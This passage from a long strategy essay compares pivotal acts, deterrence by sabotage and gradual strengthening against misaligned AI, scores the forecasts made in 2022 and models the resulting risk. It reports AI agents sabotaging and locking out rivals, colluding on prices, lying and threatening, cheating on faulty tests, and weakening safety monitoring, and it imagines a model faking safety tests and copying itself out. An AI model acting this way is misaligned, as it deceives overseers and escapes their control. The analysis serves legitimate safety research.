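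They regard this as the default because sabotage is easier than protection. Missiles can destroy a data center above ground. Building one underground would cost far more and take three to five times as long, giving rivals years to interfere. They expect a "potentially stable" stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, while a saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst and forecaster, argued against deterrence by sabotage in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025).

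One reason for doubt is that states may not notice a dangerous project in time, especially if progress depends more on new algorithms than on large new buildings. They may also disagree about when ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance. Even a successful attack may only delay a project. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as a precedent, but it did not end Iran's enrichment program. If each act of sabotage sets a project back by four months, a rival has to succeed three times a year to keep it from advancing.

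Deterrence by sabotage requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defenses. But peace is more stable if each state's means of defense and retaliation can survive a first strike. These two requirements conflict if the same data center trains a country's next model and runs its cyberdefenses, because an attack meant to delay the training would look like the start of a war.

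Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence by sabotage needs maintenance. They want states to agree on what each level of sabotage means, keep large data centers away from cities, and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. They suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a project's code and report only whether it complies. With these additions, deterrence depends on much of the same checking and communication as a treaty.

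If the threat of rivals attacking first is credible, it also applies to a pivotal act. A state that prepares to disable everyone else's AI gives its rivals a very strong reason to attack first, even if its own AI is perfectly aligned.

### Losing influence without a war

Humanity could also lose control without any attack. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes companies that automate their management and trade more and more with one another. Each does what its market rewards, until the automated economy no longer depends on people and starts to destroy resources they need to live. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the concern to culture and government. Companies and states have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in all these roles, they lose much of their bargaining power.

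Alignment to individual principals may not prevent this. Suppose a company whose managers approve every major decision grows 20% a year, and one that leaves all decisions to AI grows 30%. If fully automated companies start with a tenth of the economy, they have half of it after about 27 years. If they grow 100% a year instead, it takes a little over four years. An owner who insists on human approval falls behind even if every AI obeys its owner perfectly.

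A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* thought a peaceful loss of control was more plausible than a war between human principals, at least before superintelligence. People would hand over more decisions as AIs became able to make them, until most of the important actors were AIs. Herd replied that it matters a great deal whether people remain even nominally in charge, because if they do, they could retire on what the AIs produce.

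Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption supports a similar reply. People who own capital and have aligned AI can invest as well as anyone else, so they should be able to keep their share of the world's wealth. But that protects only people who already have wealth. Someone who lives on wages loses income and influence when AI can do the same work for less, and has to rely on political rights that may no longer have economic power behind them.

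Aligned AIs could also help people notice gradual disempowerment and agree on a remedy, such as a law requiring human approval for certain decisions. A government can impose such a law on every company in its territory, but no authority can impose one on rival states. This makes disempowerment hardest to stop between rival states, which are also the most likely to go to war.

### What groups of AI agents do

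Researchers have begun to study how AI agents behave in groups, though with much weaker systems than the ones in this dispute. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the experiment most like a conflict between rivals. Three copies of one model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts and wrote programs to shut down one another's work.

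Newer models usually made peace. Of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. In some of the Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out before reversing course. These results are encouraging for conflicts that arise from contradictory instructions, but they are weaker evidence about war, because the agents were copies of the same model and nobody had ordered them to defeat the others. An AI whose government orders it to disable a rival would have to disobey to make peace.

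Agents can also collude. When Anthropic had agents compete as sellers and gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and they matched one another's prices even without the channel. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same time. Similar AIs on opposite sides might therefore keep the peace for a while and then break it at the same time.

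*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) warns that fixing one of these problems can worsen another. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out.

The largest study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), is about agents on the same team. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and the design and predictions of each experiment were recorded in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and allowed them to report the problem instead.

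When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

Vaid also placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating after three rounds from 30% to 12%. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

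These results show that an AI that behaves well alone may not behave well in a group. They do not show that a well-aligned AI will misbehave when those around it do. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments mostly used one OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The effect was also limited, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their second problem.

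Vaid's agents worked for the same principal, so the study is not evidence about whether AIs that serve rivals would go to war. It is more relevant to whether their good behavior would last. If one AI breaks an agreement and nobody objects, others may take that as permission. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes cheating that spread in a similar way in another experiment, where agents looking for good techniques in a shared library found fraudulent proofs that the system had accepted.

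### Where the US-China talks stand

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials thought Washington could learn from the talks how far China had advanced and what risks it faced. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments established a regular dialogue and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

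The American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, and that the Chinese statement simply calls it an AI dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On November 11, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced that it had begun.

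An incident channel could prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that interactions between AI agents could make it harder to predict how a cyber incident will escalate, which would make such a channel more useful. But a government can lie over the channel, and the announced measures do not let either country inspect the other's AI projects. They also set no limits on AI development that an inspector could check.

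### When more aligned AIs add safety

Each additional aligned AI is another possible defender and another possible aggressor. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several superintelligences to one, mainly because some may be aligned even if others are not. If each has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single superintelligence gives humanity a 10% chance of having an advocate, while a large population would include many advocates. But they acknowledge that a long war between AIs could still kill human bystanders.

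If all the AIs are aligned, that advantage disappears, and the question is whether newcomers stop more attacks than they start. Suppose each principal has a 2% chance per year of ordering an attack. The table compares the yearly chance of a successful attack in two cases. In the first, every other principal has an independent 50% chance of stopping the attack. In the second, an attack has a 50% chance of success regardless of the number of other principals.

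| Number of principals | Each of the others may stop an attack | Extra defenders make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 10% |

Adding a sixth principal to a world of five generally makes it safer only if doing so cuts an attack's chance of success by more than a sixth. Such a cut is plausible if the newcomer can survive a first strike, watches the others closely, and would help a victim. It is less plausible if all the defenders run the same software, because one flaw could disable them together. More varied AIs would reduce that danger, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that such AIs may also be harder to align by a single method.

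Studies of great powers offer little guidance on how many rivals should have aligned AIs. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* questions even the common belief that a world of several powers is more dangerous for the United States than a world of two. The kind of rival that has the AIs probably matters more than the number. A few governments with secure defenses and mutual inspections could make an attack by any one of them hopeless. Thousands of private owners would add danger if any of them could use an AI to cause irreversible harm before the others could respond.

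## How the predictions of 2022 have held up

Many of the answers so far depend on forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built. Yudkowsky, Christiano and their colleagues have been making such forecasts for years, and we now know how a few of them turned out. Whoever did better deserves somewhat more trust on the questions that are still open.

### How much one outcome is worth

An outcome favors one forecaster over another only to the extent that they gave it different probabilities. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and the first gives an event a 60% chance while the second gives it 30%. If the event happens, the odds that the first forecaster has the better view rise from even to 60:30, or a 67% chance. If it doesn't happen, they fall to 40:70, or a 36% chance. If both had said 60%, the outcome wouldn't favor either forecaster, however dramatic it was.

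This rule excludes much of what people cite from 2022. For example, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that there might be no "fire alarm", meaning an event that convinces everyone of the danger in time. If none comes, both will have been right, so it won't be evidence for one side over the other.

It is also easy to count the same success several times by mistake. If five independent outcomes each favor one side by 2 to 1, together they favor it by 32 to 1. But if all five happened because AI improved gradually, they are little more evidence than one outcome would be. Yudkowsky also attached few numbers to his claims, so anyone who scores them has to guess what odds he would have given.

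### The 2026 reassessment of *AGI Ruin*

In April 2026, a LessWrong user compared the 43 points in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* with what had happened since 2022. The user, who is not an alignment researcher, still agreed with most of the list but concluded that Christiano's predictions had held up better than Yudkowsky's.

AI had improved steadily, without a sudden leap, even though companies already used it heavily in AI research. Companies were training it much as Christiano expected, on large numbers of short tasks with quick feedback. It was also doing valuable work before it could take over the world. The reviewer's example was computer security, where AI could read a program's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases overnight, but the reviewer could have understood almost all of what it did from an explanation. Gradual strengthening relies largely on checkable work like this.

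Suppose Christiano's view implied an 80% chance of steady progress up to April 2026, and Yudkowsky's implied 50%. Observing that progress would then shift even odds to 1.6 to 1 in Christiano's favor. Three independent findings of that strength would make the odds about 4 to 1, but these three are not independent, because AI that improves steadily is also more likely to become useful before it becomes dangerous.

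Some of the reassessment already needs revision. The reviewer wrote that models accept new instructions mid-task and that the classic failures of human control had not appeared in practical use. Six months later, OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring. METR's October estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled gives less reason for revision, because both Yudkowsky and Christiano expected the final stage of AI development to be short.

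### Objections to the verdict

Several commenters objected that *AGI Ruin* is about much stronger systems than those available in 2026. Yudkowsky has often said that someone can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. The reviewer answered that some of Yudkowsky's opponents did predict the path, and cited those predictions when they disagreed with him, so they may understand the rocket better. One commenter thought this overstated the difference between them and Yudkowsky, since Christiano had made mistakes too and nobody had predicted the path precisely.

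Danger may also rise suddenly while capability rises smoothly. A commenter imagined a series of harmless models followed by one that is only slightly more capable but can fake its safety tests and copy itself out of the company. Anyone who expects such a threshold also expects quiet years before it, so the quiet years up to 2026 are little evidence against it and no evidence for it.

Progress in capability could speed up without warning. One critic of Christiano describes progress as the higher of two curves, one for existing methods and one for AI designed to improve itself. Suppose existing methods double capability every six months, while a new method starts at about a thousandth of their level but doubles capability every month. The new method overtakes them after about a year, and until then anyone who measures only the best system sees a steady trend.

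Commenters also disagreed about what had already happened. *AGI Ruin* argues that an AI trained to solve useful problems will also become able to solve problems nobody wants it to solve. The reviewer called this wrong in practice, because companies spend billions of dollars training AI for particular fields and it improves most in those fields. Habryka replied that models trained to write software also become better lawyers, and that writing software is one of the skills to worry about. AI companies could probably determine how much training in one field improves performance in others, but their employees rarely discuss it in public.

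### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky won the clearest numerical test. In November 2021, he and Christiano discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

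Christiano measured the stakes in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in someone's favor. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had given that a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI did, Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano later clarified on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the AI had to exist before the competition, since Yudkowsky had at one point said "by the end of 2025".

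On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's problems. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked under the same time limits as the contestants and without tools or the internet. It scored 35 out of 42, the equivalent of five complete solutions to the six problems. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

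Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. The first change moves the odds from 3:7 to even, which implies he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if there would be a hard takeoff as if there wouldn't. He planned to update less if the AI won without being able to solve the hardest problems.

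Christiano also said the bet would be weak evidence about the wider dispute, because he was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a surprise there would reveal little about whether progress is smooth where many companies compete. One commenter believed that most people in deep learning would have gone higher than Yudkowsky's 16%. Another put the chance at 30%, which by the same scoring earns them nearly as much credit over Yudkowsky as he earned over Christiano.

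### Christiano's reported change of mind

Christiano may have moved further since then. A participant in the discussion of the 2026 reassessment wrote that Christiano had told them a few days earlier that he now put the chance of slow takeoff, by his own economic test, at only 40%. This report is second-hand and does not include his reasons.

If "hard takeoff" in his 2022 post meant failing the same test, his probability of a slow takeoff has dropped from 70% to 40%, or from odds of 7:3 to 2:3. This shift by a factor of 3.5 is larger than he had said the Olympiad alone would justify, so other evidence probably contributed.

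The change brings Christiano closer to Yudkowsky on how long takeoff will last, but not necessarily on whether AI will improve in jumps. Suppose AI's economic output grows tenfold every year at a steady rate, while human output grows by 3%. The whole economy would grow by only about a quarter in the four years before its first one-year doubling. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires it to double in those four years, so this takeoff counts as fast even though AI's output never jumps. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, criticizes "fast" and "slow" takeoff as very unclear concepts, and the 40% figure illustrates the problem. Still, if the report is accurate, Christiano now expects weaker AI to have less time to transform the world before much stronger AI arrives.

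### What governments did

Another forecast concerned politics. Critch argued in 2022 that AI companies could win over outsiders by demonstrating alarming capabilities. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the same approach had failed with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. People had demonstrated the danger and proposed rules, but the world had still not banned the research. Wentworth considered gain-of-function research an easier case than AI, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and no giant industry is pushing for the research.

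Wentworth later returned to the discussion of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, apparently around the end of 2023, and wrote that he should "probably lose at least some Bayes points" because governments had moved "marginally closer" to stopping work on AI capabilities over the past year. He added that the loss might not be large, because there was no ban and he did not expect one.

Wentworth's concession is about governments' willingness to act, and it came after a single year of unusual attention to AI. Three years later, Congress still had not passed a law on frontier AI. Wentworth gave no probability for his objection, so nobody can score it as a forecast. He also did not withdraw his main claim from 2022, that one developer acting alone would be far more likely to complete a pivotal act than many governments acting together, even allowing for how others would react.

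Yudkowsky's position on international agreements has changed too, though perhaps less than it seems. The 2026 reassessment notes that *AGI Ruin* says the world can't just decide not to build AGI, whereas Yudkowsky now campaigns for a treaty. A commenter replied that *AGI Ruin* allowed for a delay if the powerful actors held back. It said only that weaker actors would eventually succeed unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere, which is what the proposed treaty tries to achieve.

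### What other researchers thought

Agreement among researchers is weaker evidence than a correct forecast, but it shows whether Christiano's objections were unusual. In 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave their personal opinions of *AGI Ruin* in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The table counts the ratings in that document's detailed comments. Not everyone commented on every claim.

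| Claim | Agree or mostly agree | Unclear | Disagree or mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Building only weak AI is not enough | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A pivotal act is necessary | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No weak act would be sufficient | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A pivotal act requires an AI that could kill everybody | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The third row is easy to misread. The team thought somebody had to end the acute risk period, but rejected the idea that a small group had to do it with one unilateral action. Even the person who mostly agreed thought a strategy that people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. A team member later said most of them thought a single "gameboard-flipping" act was unlikely to be necessary.

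All three people who agreed with the claim in the fourth row added conditions, so the row is weaker support for Yudkowsky than it appears. One agreed only if a pivotal act had to be a single powerful action, and another only if it had to prevent every other AGI from being created. The person who disagreed thought engineering might provide a solution that doesn't need a general-purpose agent, or perhaps any AI. So the team's answers depended heavily on what counts as a pivotal act.

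Some of the team had read Christiano's reply and cited it in their comments, so their opinions are not fully independent of his. A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research provided a better check by privately listing disagreements with *AGI Ruin* before seeing Christiano's. The student then compared the two lists and found 11 points in common, including that a pivotal act might not be the only way to prevent unaligned AI and that Yudkowsky's arguments for a fast takeoff were too imprecise for his confidence. The student had not published the list earlier, partly for fear of looking like a self-important newcomer. If others stayed silent for similar reasons, the published debate from 2022 understates how many people disagreed with Yudkowsky.

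More than a year after the DeepMind survey, the person who ran it expected that the team's views had changed little or had moved somewhat further from Yudkowsky's. The same person had become more optimistic about global cooperation and thought AI's ability to deceive was so far lagging slightly behind its usefulness for alignment. That assessment came before models began to identify their situation as a possible test so often.

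The organizer had hoped other groups would repeat the survey, but had not seen any do so. Later studies covered broader subjects. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts about why they disagree, and *Big Picture AI Safety* drew on 17 interviews about the overall strategic situation.

### Questions the forecasts hardly touch

The settled forecasts are mostly about how AI would improve and what it would be useful for. They somewhat support the idea that weaker AI can do protective work, which matters for the gap between a and b. But nobody has attempted a pivotal act, so there is no track record for s, the chance that one would work. Nor has any misaligned system seriously tried to defeat aligned systems that were already stronger. The 2022 forecasts therefore provide almost no evidence on v₀ or on whether strategy-stealing would work.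 They also provide almost no evidence on whether defenses would eventually beat attacks by superhuman AI, or whether rival states with such AI would stay at peace.

Some forecasts are still open. In September 2022, Yudkowsky created a prediction market on whether researchers would look inside a language model by the end of 2026 and find a useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He traded the probability down to 25%. A yes resolution would count against his pessimism about understanding AI from the inside, though one new pattern would be far from enough to verify that a powerful system is aligned.

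The most relevant open forecast concerns economic growth. When Yudkowsky and Christiano arranged the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky said that a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but they had trouble finding terms that would pay out in time. Christiano thought Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

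## Which strategy each set of answers favors

Nobody has measured the quantities in the model, so the inputs here are illustrative and the results are not forecasts. But readers can change one answer at a time to see how much the conclusion depends on it, and so which disagreements matter. The base case assumes two attempts a year (n), a one-in-five chance that each goes wrong (m), a 50% chance at the start that a misaligned system wins (v₀), a two-year hardening time (H) and a six-month lead (L). With these inputs, the chance that no later misaligned system ever wins is 73%.

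### One answer at a time

To compare the strategies, suppose an AI strong enough for a pivotal act has a 40% chance of being aligned (a), a weaker AI that is enough for gradual strengthening has a 70% chance (b), and the act has a 60% chance of working (s). The act then has a 24% chance of succeeding (40% × 60%), if the developer can finish it within the lead. Gradual strengthening has a 51% chance (70% × 73%).

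Both plans need an aligned AI. The act's 60% and the world's 73% both leave out the chance of getting one, and comparing them makes the strategies look close. The act's 24% includes that chance, so comparing it with the world's 73% makes the act look hopeless.

The last column of the table shows how likely the act must be to work, given an aligned AI, before it becomes the better choice.

| Answer changed | No later misaligned system wins | Gradual strengthening succeeds | Value of s the act needs |
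|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 73% | 51% | Even 100% is too low |
| Alignment is easy to repeat (m = 0.02) | 97% | 68% | Even 100% is too low |
| Two-year lead | 86% | 60% | Even 100% is too low |
| Six attempts a year | 39% | 27% | 69% |
| Slow hardening (H = 10) | 15% | 10% | 26% |
| Defenses never improve | 13.5% after ten years, then toward zero | 9% after ten years, then toward zero | 24% after ten years, then toward zero |

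The percentages in the last two rows are similar but cover different periods. If hardening is slow, the chance of escaping forever is 15%, and the chance of getting through the first ten years after the lead is 30%. If defenses never improve, the 13.5% chance covers only those ten years.

### The break-even point

The two strategies are equally good when the chance that no later misaligned system wins is 34%, because 70% of 34% is 24%. Starting from the base case, these are the changes that would get there:

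- The hardening time rises from 2 years to 5.8.
- The chance that an attempt goes wrong rises from 0.2 to 0.69.
- The number of attempts rises from 2 a year to 6.9.

No other single change is enough for the act to match gradual strengthening. If every misaligned system were certain to win at the start, gradual strengthening would still succeed 38% of the time, and with no lead it would succeed 47% of the time. An act that was certain to work would succeed only 40% of the time, because its AI might not be aligned. For better alignment alone to make the act match gradual strengthening, a would have to be 0.85, which is higher than b, even though the stronger AI should be at least as hard to align.

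The cumulative hazard is most sensitive to the hardening time. Making the hardening time 10% longer raises the hazard by about 12.5%, while a 10% increase in n, m or v₀ raises it by 10% and a 10% longer lead lowers it by 2.5%. The hardening time is also one of the least certain inputs, because hardening could plausibly take anywhere from a few months to forever, depending on how institutions behave.

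A reader who is unsure which of two values of the hardening time H is right should average the chances of success under each, not the times themselves. If H is either two years or ten, the decisive act is better only if the reader is more than 67% confident that H is ten. If the two possibilities are instead that H is two years or that defenses never improve, the reader needs to be more than 53% confident that they never improve.

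The gap between a and b also matters a great deal. If the weaker AI is no easier to align than the stronger one, with a and b both at 0.4, gradual strengthening succeeds 29% of the time and the break-even hardening time drops to three years.

### What would make defenses fail for good

In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre works out when a preemptive act is necessary, assuming that several AI systems of similar ability exist, so that none dominates from the start. On that assumption, the act is necessary if some way of fighting can be developed cheaply or secretly and favors either attackers over defenders or a slightly cleverer side over a better-equipped one.

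To illustrate how intelligence trades off against equipment, Tyre imagines two AIs that command fleets of drones, one 50% smarter than the other. He asks how many extra drones the less intelligent AI needs to make up the difference. If a few are enough, incumbents with a thousand times as many chips are fairly safe, but if no realistic number is enough, their extra resources hardly help.

Cost matters because governments can ban a weapon that is expensive and hard to hide. Nuclear weapons strongly favor attackers, but they require scarce uranium and a complicated industry, and only about nine states have them.

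Tyre thinks both conditions probably hold. An attacker can choose the most favorable way of fighting, and each new generation of AI makes new technologies possible, which might favor attackers even if earlier ones did not. If each generation has a 5% chance of producing a weapon of this kind, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten generations will produce one. This corresponds to the row of the model where defenses never improve, unless the chance shrinks with each generation.

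One reader objected that Russia also had many ways to attack Ukraine and still could not demolish it. Tyre was unsure how to answer, but suggested that conquerors are held back because they usually want to keep what they attack. The objection still shows that an attacker can have many options without having a decisive one.

### Answers that move together

Changing one answer at a time also ignores how the answers are related. Suppose takeoff is much faster than in the base case. The leader's advantage grows, so s rises from 0.6 to 0.8. A hostile newcomer may also leap ahead, so v₀ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and since laws and construction can't keep up, the hardening time doubles to four years. With these changes alone, the act succeeds 32% of the time and gradual strengthening 23%. But a fast takeoff also leaves less time to check the AI. If that lowers a from 0.4 to 0.2 and b from 0.7 to 0.5,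 both strategies succeed 16% of the time.

Adding developers can also either raise or lower the risk, because each one makes attempts but can also help defend. If the number of developers doubles and attempts rise from two to four a year, the chance that a misaligned system wins has to halve, from 0.5 to 0.25, to keep the world as safe as before. If it falls only to 0.4, the chance that no such system ever wins drops from 73% to 61%.

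The opposite mistake is to count one consideration twice. Suppose someone learns that organizations are slow to repair their software and raises their estimate of the hardening time from two years to ten. The chance that no misaligned system wins then falls to 15%. If they also raise v₀ to 0.9 because of the same fact, that chance falls to 3%. Both changes may be right, but the second needs its own evidence, such as a demonstration that intruders can do lasting damage in unrepaired systems.

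### Four coherent positions

The table gives four internally consistent sets of answers. They are close to the views of Yudkowsky, Christiano, Byrnes and Herd, but none of the four has endorsed these numbers. All rows keep two attempts a year and a six-month lead.

| Close to | a | s | b | m | v₀ | H | Pivotal act | Gradual strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Never | 8% | Practically 0% |
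| Christiano | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 years | 12% | 64% |
| Byrnes | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Never | 7% | Practically 0% |
| Herd | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2 years | 35% | 28% after 20 years |

**Yudkowsky** thinks any AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to protect anybody, so both strategies need the same dangerous system. The act has the better chance of success, but that chance is only 8%, which helps explain why Yudkowsky and MIRI now campaign for a halt instead. The conclusion would change if AI became very useful well before it was dangerous, because that would affect both b and the hardening time. If b rose to 0.5 and the hardening time became two years, gradual strengthening would succeed 16% of the time, twice as often as the act.

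**Christiano.** In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expects AI to help with research early and governments to strongly resist a takeover by a company, so b is high and s is low. These answers favor gradual strengthening. Even if defenses never improved, the danger would be only 6% a year, and the act would not become the better choice until about 29 years after the lead ran out. That possibility is a reason to switch to the act only for someone who expects the danger to last for decades and nobody to find a third option in the meantime.

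**Byrnes** gets almost the same numbers as Yudkowsky for a different reason. In *Foom and Doom 1* (June 2025), he predicts that superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI, closer to the human brain, and not from large language models, the kind companies sell today. He expects that someone could train this new kind from scratch on something like one gaming chip. It might go from "basically useless" to superintelligent in two years or less, before it came into wide use.

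If Byrnes is right, weaker AI cannot use up the free energy in advance. He points out that an opportunity exists only for someone clever enough to take it, so a world full of mediocre AIs would still be full of opportunities for a superintelligence. He argues that adding intermediate steps doesn't help, because at least one would still be large enough to let a newcomer overpower everything that came before it. He sees only two hopeful ways to use such an AI, which are to have it perform a pivotal act or to let it do good on its own judgment. He dislikes the first because it gives one system the power to take over the world.

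A halt enforced through chips would not help much either. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of the computing power used in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's would be about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which is a fiftieth of the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, though just above the level at which monitoring begins.

Byrnes's conclusion would change if language models turned out to lead to superintelligence. With b at 0.5 and the other values from the base case, gradual strengthening would succeed 37% of the time. Byrnes expected to find out "quite soon". His test for general intelligence was whether an AI could found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help. In a later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he still expected superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI.

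**Herd.** Herd expects alignment to work and worries about what people will order aligned AIs to do. The model leaves out war, so the table adds a 5% chance each year that some owner's attack causes an irreversible catastrophe. With that risk, the decisive act becomes the better choice after about 16 years. A workable peace would make gradual strengthening the better choice if it kept the danger below 4% a year over twenty years, or below 0.8% a year over a century. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd suggests that a handful of governments could survive for a while and use the time to act together.

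### Strengthening first, with an act in reserve

A developer could begin with gradual strengthening, watch how quickly defenses improve, and turn to a pivotal act only if those defenses are failing. A reader of Tyre's post proposed a more limited version, in which the strongest friendly AI waits until it can tell that a particular system is hostile, then stops that system before it gathers resources.

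Suppose the hardening time is equally likely to be two years or ten, and nobody knows which at the start. Assume also that the stronger AI can be aligned only if the weaker one is. Gradual strengthening alone then succeeds 31% of the time. The table shows what a reserve adds.

| When the developer learns that hardening is slow | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Before the lead runs out | 38% |
| A year after, if the act still works 60% of the time | 36% |
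| A year after, if rivals' progress has lowered that to 40% | 32% |
| Never | 31% |

So the reserve can add as much as seven percentage points, but only if the warning comes early. It may also lead rivals who fear the plan to race, whether or not the developer ever acts, as Critch warned in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. If that raises m from 0.2 to 0.3, the best case falls from 38% to 34%. With a warning a year after the lead, the chance falls from 36% to 31%, no better than having no reserve.

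The plan also affects who works at the company. According to *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the plan needs people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and they will tend to distrust the neighboring institutions whose help gradual strengthening requires. These people would also have the access inside the company needed to misuse the AI.

### A process shared among states

Tyre concluded that the world probably needs something like a pivotal act, but left open whether one actor, a state or a coalition should carry it out. A coalition would face less retaliation, because some of the likely opponents would be members, and it might have more time for checking. Suppose these advantages raise a to 0.55 and s to 0.8. If the coalition formed and held together, its act would succeed 44% of the time. The coalition would therefore need at least a 55% chance of forming and holding together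 to beat the lone developer's 24%. Even if it were certain to form, the joint act would still be worse than gradual strengthening in the base case.

People on both sides tend to compare an ideal version of their own plan with a realistic version of the other. Defenders of a pivotal act compare a competent developer that keeps its secret with governments as they are, while defenders of a shared process compare states that keep their word with a company that blunders into a war. The estimated chance that either plan succeeds should also include the chance that somebody attempts it. One commenter on Herd's post expected AI companies not to block others, because doing so would be risky, probably illegal and none of their business. If only half of the developers able to carry out a pivotal act would try, the 24% becomes 12%.

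### Buying time with a halt or a slowdown

A halt keeps the number of attempts close to zero while it lasts. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will they need and how much time they would provide. The table treats that time as the lead and assumes that defenses keep improving throughout.

| Political support | Time for safety work | Chance if H = 2 | Chance if H = 10 |
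|---|---|---|---|
| Strong international cooperation (Plan A) | 10 years | Over 99% | 48% |
| US government secures a lead (Plan B) | 1–3 years | 78–91% | 16–23% |
| Leading company uses its own lead (Plan C) | 2–9 months | 69–76% | 14–16% |

If hardening is slow, only the ten-year plan makes a large difference. A reader who thinks institutions are slow is therefore left with the plan that depends on them most. This is uncomfortable but consistent, because governments may be bad at thousands of small repairs and still manage one large prohibition.

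The group behind *AI 2027* published a more detailed proposal in 2026, also called Plan A. Under it, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of AI chips, audit every data center, share research, and delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years later than the group expects by default. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the responses in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* without endorsing the plan. A commenter writing as one of the plan's authors estimated about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or degrade significantly by 2040, and about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected by then.

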